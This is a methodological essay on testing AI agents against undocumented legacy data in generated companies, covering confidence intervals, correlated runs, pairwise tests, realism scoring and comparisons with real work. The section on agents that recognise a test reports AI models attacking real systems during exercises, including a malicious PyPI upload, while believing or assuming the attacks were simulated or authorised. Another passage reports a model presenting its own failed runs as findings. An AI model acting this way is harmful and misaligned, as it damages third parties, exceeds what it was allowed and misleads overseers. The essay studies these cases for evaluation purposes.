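In Eon's test of hidden facts, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 18 correct answers in 24 runs, or 75%. The usual 95% interval for a percentage is the observed value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 58% to 92%. This formula works badly for small tests. If all 24 answers were correct, the standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the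 true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

In the formula, p is the observed share, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96. For 24 correct answers out of 24, the formula gives an interval of 86% to 100%. For 18 out of 24, Gruenbaum and colleagues report 55% to 88%.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the 24 runs covered only eight questions. The model got six of them right every time and two wrong every time, so the repeats added no information about how it would do on other questions. Treating the result as 6 out of 8 gives a Wilson interval of 41% to 93%.

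Usually the runs on a question agree only partly. A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model tests, estimates how many independent tests the runs are worth:

**Effective number of tests = number of runs ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1))**

Here m is the number of runs per question, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same question. If ρ is 1, as in Claude Fable 5.1's results, 24 runs at three per question are worth 8 tests. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 for two older GPT models run 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. With correlations in that range, the same 24 runs would be worth between 9 and 15 tests.

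With a fixed number of runs, adding new questions is usually better than repeating old ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each, if results vary five times as much between tasks as between runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

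Questions from the same seed are not independent either. If one generated shop lists the old-number payments on the first page of the payments table, every question about them becomes easier. Suppose a tester asks 50 questions about each of six shops, and answers within a shop have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 questions give about as much information as 51 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

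Corrections for grouping are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups, so a tester with six shops should also show each shop's result separately. Adding seeds also leaves some features of the test unchanged. Eon's generator uses the same sentence for a given type of remark in every company, so a model that learns to recognise that sentence would do well on every seed.

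A tester comparing two agents, or a legacy task with its clean control, should use the same questions and seeds for both and analyse the difference on each question. Miller recommends this because it cancels out some of the variation in difficulty.

### Being right every time

Tests still need to be repeated to measure consistency, which matters a lot when mistakes are hard to undo. If an agent cleans up the customer table every month, and each cleanup independently has a 95% chance of being safe, the agent has only a 54% chance of getting through a year without causing harm.

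Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst run. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% all five times. If every try on every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, it would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Eon's test showed the same dependence between runs.

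*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency on questions that are easy for people. It has 544 questions in families of four. Each family has one original and three variations that change things like the wording or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

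The drop is probably larger than it would be for easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that reads database tables as text may be more consistent. But the exam uses single questions without tools, while an agent takes many steps and can fail at any of them.

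A builder can make similar families for the shop by changing the customers' names, the order of the rows and the wording of the request. An agent that keeps the old row in one version and deletes it in another has probably not understood why the row matters.

### Combinations of conditions

Some failures occur only when several conditions meet. One of the forty customers might also have signed up twice, so that she has three rows and the agent should delete exactly one. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten yes/no conditions already have 1,024. *Pairwise testing* reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Three yes/no conditions need four tests instead of eight:

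| Test customer | Old account number | Signed up twice | Address out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Every pair of columns includes all four combinations of yes and no. No customer has all three conditions, so these tests could miss an agent that fails only when the duplicate row has a different address and the customer also has an old number.

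The savings grow with the number of conditions. In *Combinatorial Software Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that a machine with 20 controls of ten settings each has 10^20 combinations, but 180 tests cover every pair of settings. For ten yes/no conditions, 13 tests cover every three-way combination. They cite studies in which pairwise tests could find between 50% and 97% of software faults. One fault in a medical device needed four conditions at once, including that exactly 31 days had passed.

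NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes from such studies that nearly all software failures involve at most six conditions. That evidence comes from ordinary programs, and agents may be different. A faulty program usually fails whenever the conditions are met, but an agent may fail only some of the time. If an agent fails on 20% of runs with a certain combination, a single run will probably miss the problem, and three runs will reveal it only 49% of the time.

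History also rules out some combinations. For example, customers with old account numbers joined before the shop began recording marketing consent, so a test in which one of them has given consent would describe a customer who cannot exist.

Pairwise tests are good for finding failures but not for estimating how common those failures are, because the tests include rare combinations far more often than real work does. Their results belong in a list of failures, separate from the weighted estimate.

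### Where the shares come from

Reliability engineers call the list of situations and their shares an *operational profile*. The profile can affect a result more than the choice of model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites two reading tests on which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. If nine tenths of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the expected score is 87%. With those shares reversed, it is 59%.

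The best source is usually a query over production data. The shop can count the old-format numbers that received a payment in the past year and check how many of the agent's requests concern those customers. But somebody has to know about the condition to write the query.

Counts of support tickets are easier to get but less reliable. A customer whose payment fails will probably complain, while one whose consent the agent misread may never find out. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from patients and doctors. They advise in their guidance against using reporting rates to estimate how often side effects occur, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Tickets are better for discovering that a condition exists, and a query can then count it.

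If there is no query to run, the tester can get a range from long-serving staff or a usage log. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adds a small number of imaginary requests, s, to a log of M requests. If m of the logged requests belong to a group, the group's share is between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). For example, if a log of 1,000 requests includes no old-number customers and s = 2, their share is between 0 and 0.2%. The expected cost per 100,000 customers is then between about 2,900 and 103,000, so the log is far too short to settle the question.

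Sometimes each group's share of an agent's tasks keeps changing because people find new uses for the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that agents in general have no fixed mix of tasks over which to average a failure rate. In that case, the tester should report each group's failure rate, interval and number of independent tests, and give the overall failure rate for several plausible mixes instead of a single figure.

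It also helps to calculate the share at which a decision would change. With the failure rates and costs above, old-number customers cause more than half of the expected cost if there are at least six of them per 100,000. The manager may not know whether the shop has 40 such customers or 200, but either number makes protecting them the priority.

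## Whether results carry over to real organisations

The cost estimate for the shop assumes that the agent fails as often on real old-number customers as on generated ones. That assumption could be wrong for several reasons, most of which a tester can check separately.

### What realism scores measure

No real company exists that matches a generated one record for record. Gruenbaum and colleagues therefore score Eon's companies against reference targets, such as the usual mix of ticket priorities. Most targets come from Eon's operational data or published statistics, and the rest are estimates. The scorecard has five parts, each scored from 0 to 100:

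| Part | What it checks | A sign of generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The spread of values in each field | Urgent tickets are as common as minor ones |
| Joint | Whether related fields move together | Large customers spend no more than small ones |
| Temporal | Working hours, weekends, quarter ends and the order of events | Calls about a deal take place before the deal opens |
| Structural | How records are distributed among customers | Every customer has the same number of tickets |
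| Content | The variety and coherence of the text | A ticket's subject is a permissions failure, but its body discusses an export |

A second program, the detector, searches for signs that data was generated, such as customers called Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps that advance in identical steps, or the same filler sentence in hundreds of records. It reports the share of records with at least one such sign.

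The researchers wrote both programs, then improved the generator in several passes, each time fixing whatever had scored worst. After five passes, the mean score over 23 companies rose from 61.8 to 97.0, and the share of flagged records fell from 55.2% to zero. The lowest-scoring company had 48.6 points at the start and 92.8 at the end. During these passes, the researchers found that some checks unfairly penalised small companies, so they corrected those checks and rescored the original data as well.

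The data clearly improved, but the researchers had fixed everything the detector looks for, so a score of zero is unsurprising. They also score every change on a seed they never used during development, which guards against tuning the generator to particular companies, but not against tuning it to the scorecard and the detector. A detector written by someone else would be a harder test, as would asking people to sort real support tickets from generated ones. Gruenbaum and colleagues concede that a stronger detector might distinguish their template text from human writing.

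The scores also don't cover the evidence for hidden facts, such as the stock remarks that Gruenbaum and colleagues add to the ends of unrelated calls. A detector that looks for sentences repeated across hundreds of records would miss a remark that appears once per company. A simple check is to give a model the transcript without the question and ask which line seems out of place. If the model usually picks the added remark, an agent can find the evidence without understanding why it matters.

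SynthCorp's simulated bank uses the same table layout as a real Czech bank whose transactions are public, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the two. Weekends account for 28.3% of transactions in the simulation and 29.1% in the real data. The busiest fifth of accounts make 29% of transactions in the simulation and 37% in the real data. In the simulation, 7.7% of daily account balances do not add up, because the simulated payroll works from outdated balances. All the real balances add up.

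Zhang and colleagues argue that realistic values matter little when the test is whether an agent can find the right table and rule. This is reasonable for the share of weekend transactions, but less so for the balances. An agent looking for traces of past events has good reason to investigate a balance that doesn't add up, but here the cause would be a fault in the generator.

None of these measures shows whether real companies have the legacy conditions included in the test. Incident reports and experienced staff can both provide evidence of this. For example, three consultants noticed that Argo-Bench had no deprecated tables.

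### Supplying the missing fact

An agent that deletes the forty old rows may not know about the bank arrangement, or it may know and still do the job badly. The clean control can't fully separate these explanations, because it removes the arrangement altogether. A better experiment leaves the shop as it is and tells the agent progressively more:

| Added to the request | What it means if the agent needs this much to succeed |
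|---|---|
| Nothing | It found and used the evidence by itself |
| "Some rows that look like duplicates may still be in use." | It could find the evidence but had no reason to look |
| "Forty customers still pay under their old account numbers." | It could not find or interpret the evidence |
| A list of the forty rows | It could not work out which rows the fact applied to |

If the agent still deletes the rows after receiving the list, it has a problem besides missing knowledge. The agents in SWE-Shield often broke design constraints even after reading them.

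*Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (February 2026), which gives agents corrections based on their earlier mistakes, comes close to this experiment. In one part of Spider 2.0, Agarwal and colleagues used 34 questions to write the corrections and tested GPT-4.1 on the other 101. Its accuracy rose from 27.7% to 44.6%. The corrections fixed the answers to 18.1% of the questions and spoiled 1.2%. (The study describes these as shares of the agent's wrong and right answers, but they match the overall gain only as shares of all questions.)

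When the researchers supplied all 80 corrections at once, accuracy reached only 35.6%. It was much higher when they selected about four corrections for each part of a query. A tester who gives the agent a long company handbook could therefore see little improvement and wrongly conclude that missing knowledge did not cause the agent's errors.

Some of the gain may come from the procedure rather than the knowledge. The system asks the agent to revise its first attempt, which raises the average number of model calls per question from 12.0 to 15.9. When Agarwal and colleagues ran the same procedure with other material, past questions with their correct queries gave 32.7%, and facts that a model had written in a single step gave 36.7%. The content of the corrections therefore seems to account for at least 8 points of the improvement. A supplied-fact experiment should include a similar comparison,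 in which the agent receives true but irrelevant facts of about the same length.

These corrections came from other questions, so they did not always include the fact needed to answer a new one. In a generated company, the simulation log contains that fact, and the tester can supply it word for word.

SynthCorp's results show the effect of wider access to information on newer models. The table gives accuracy on all 256 tasks:

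| Model | Table layouts only | With one document | Agent with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 33.3% | 42.3% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41.9% | 56.2% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 71.2% | 86.6% |

Giving the models one document raised scores by 9 to 17 points, and letting them search raised scores by another 12 to 20. The first gain is fairly good evidence that the models lacked knowledge, since nothing else changed. The second is harder to interpret, because an agent with search tools can read more documents but can also run a query, look at the result and correct its mistakes.

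A keyword search selected the single document, sometimes poorly. For the logistics company, the extra document lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 77.2% to 63.2% and Gemma's from 66.7% to 47.4%. These drops are uncertain because there were only 19 tasks, but they are another reason to supply the exact fact instead of whatever a search returns.

### Newcomers and long-serving employees

A score of 50% on hidden facts means little unless we know how people would score, and that depends on which people are tested. Someone who has worked at the shop since 2018 already knows about the banks, so comparing an agent with that person confuses skill with memory.

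It is fairer to compare the agent with a skilled newcomer than with a long-serving employee. The newcomer should have the same tools as the agent, including the ability to run scripts, and enough time to use them. If newcomers usually find the answer, the evidence is good enough to blame an agent that misses it. The long-serving employee can instead check the answer key and show how much the missing knowledge helps.

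| Newcomer | Long-serving employee | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The evidence is sufficient and the key is sound |
| Wrong | Right | The answer depends on knowledge that is hard or impossible to find in the data, so the agent may need someone to ask |
| Right | Wrong | The employee's knowledge is out of date, or the key is wrong in the same way as the newcomer |
| Wrong | Wrong | The question or its key may be faulty |

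BIRD's designers similarly tested people with and without the sentences of background knowledge. The sentences helped people and GPT-4 by about the same amount, which suggests that the model lacked roughly the same knowledge as a human outsider. GPT-4 scored far below people in both conditions, so missing knowledge explained only part of its failures.

A generated company has no long-serving employees, but a tester can create one by briefing somebody from the simulation log. A participant who took the same test first as an outsider and then as an insider would remember the first attempt, so the tester should use two shops generated from different seeds. Half of the participants could be briefed on the first shop and investigate the second without help, while the other half do the reverse. A newcomer's answers would be especially useful on the two Eon questions that agents almost never got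 right, because those answers could reveal a mistake in the answer key.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may be careless with data it believes is fake, or unusually careful because it suspects a trap. The best current evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

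In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding events, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the original model's reasoning was biased towards treating its surroundings as simulated, which let it continue the task.

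The model might not have behaved better even if it had drawn the right conclusion. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from points within it. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns of that incident.

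Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have relied on the models' own statements for that conclusion. Testers should be equally cautious when an agent writes "this is probably a test", since the remark does not show that the belief changed the agent's actions.

Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might therefore take such actions less often in a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from these figures.

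All of this concerns models told to attack a target, so it may not apply to an agent tidying a customer table. But Anthropic's method of editing the evidence carries over. A tester could make two copies of the shop that differ only in how artificial they look. In one, the customers have names like "Test Customer 17" and a note describes the data as simulated. The other has ordinary names and no note. If the agent deletes old rows equally often in both, these signs of a test probably don't affect it much.

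A separate comparison should test whether the agent assumes it has permission. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An agent in the shop might likewise know that the rows are real and assume that the manager has already checked them.

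### Memorised answers

A model trained on the questions and answers can pass without investigating anything. Generators make this fairly easy to check, because an unpublished seed produces a company that is not in any model's training data. The questions for Eon's second company pass the automatic checks, but the researchers have not run any agents on them.

Suppose an agent gets 18 of 24 runs right on a published company and 8 of 24 on a private one. The private questions might be harder. To check, the tester can run an older model whose training ended before the published company was released. If the older model scores no lower on the private company, memorisation is the more likely explanation for the first agent's drop.

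Even with new seeds, a model trained on many of Eon's companies could learn where to look, because the templates are fixed. Some of what it learned would be useful at work, since real contracts do omit promises that salespeople made on calls. Keeping a few templates private as well would help measure how much of an agent's skill is specific to the benchmark. The tester should also use new seeds for each round, because questions sent to a hosted model may remain in its provider's records.

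A familiar table layout seems to be a smaller problem. SynthCorp's music store uses the layout of Chinook, a public sample database that most models have probably seen. Given only the layout, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15.5% of the music store questions correctly, its lowest score on any of the seven companies. The answers depended on invented company rules, which the model could not have memorised.

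For tests based on incidents, the equivalent of a private seed is an unpublished case, such as a dangerous command that a colleague cancelled in time.

### Comparison with real work

Even if a test passes all these checks, agents may rank differently on it than they would on real work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Its graders use the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The October 2026 round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 65%.

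*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Some of those mistakes resemble failures on undocumented history. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but missed conventions in them and produced a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small an output limit, which left 22% of the runs without an answer, and then reported these failures as a finding about the tested models. Human testers can make the same mistake, which is a good reason to run a clean control.

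The 65% is probably a little low as a measure of Epoch's work as a whole. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

These results can be compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, so the two were close on the index as well as in these results. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported in November that none of the six models in the next round met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index.

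The index therefore missed a difference that could matter a lot to an employer. But if the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, two tasks could account for the whole gap.

Eon's hidden-fact test has only two models in common with the October round. Fable 5.1 did better than GPT-6 Astra on Eon's test in both agent programs, while the two were level on Epoch's tasks. Two models are far too few to judge whether the rankings agree. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, and only 12 of those match a given order exactly or differ from it by swapping one or two separate pairs of neighbours. Agreement that close would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so it would be fairly good evidence that the test and the work measure something in common.

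The choice of real work to compare against also matters. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often human judges consider the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 also did better than GPT-5.5 on Eon's first set of questions, though not by a clear margin. But a client has to write down what a freelancer needs to know, so these projects probably involve less undocumented history than an employee's work does, which makes them more useful for checking general ability than for checking the results of a legacy test.

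### Replaying a company's own past

The closest check is to test an agent on past requests from a company with old data. The company could restore a backup from March 2025, remove everything written later, and give the agent a request that an employee handled that month. Later payments would show whether the rows the employee kept were still in use. If the agent deletes a row that received a payment in April, it has made a mistake.

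A replay contains real history, including conditions that no builder would think of, and models are unlikely to have memorised it. However, it shows only the consequences of what people did. If the employee deleted a row and the agent keeps it, nobody may know which was right. The later material is also hard to remove, because the answer can survive in an email or a log, much as later commits can reveal a fix in a code repository.

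The main drawback is secrecy. The data belongs to customers and employees, so the company usually can't publish the cases, and outsiders can't check the answer keys for errors. This is a serious problem, since other researchers found the errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0 only because they could inspect the questions. A company could still publish its procedure, the number of cases and the confidence intervals, and let an outside auditor examine a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

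It could also build a generated version of each private case and run the same agents on both. If the agents rank similarly and fail for similar reasons, the generated version is a reasonable substitute that other people can inspect. If they don't, a company choosing an agent for its own data should give more weight to the replay.
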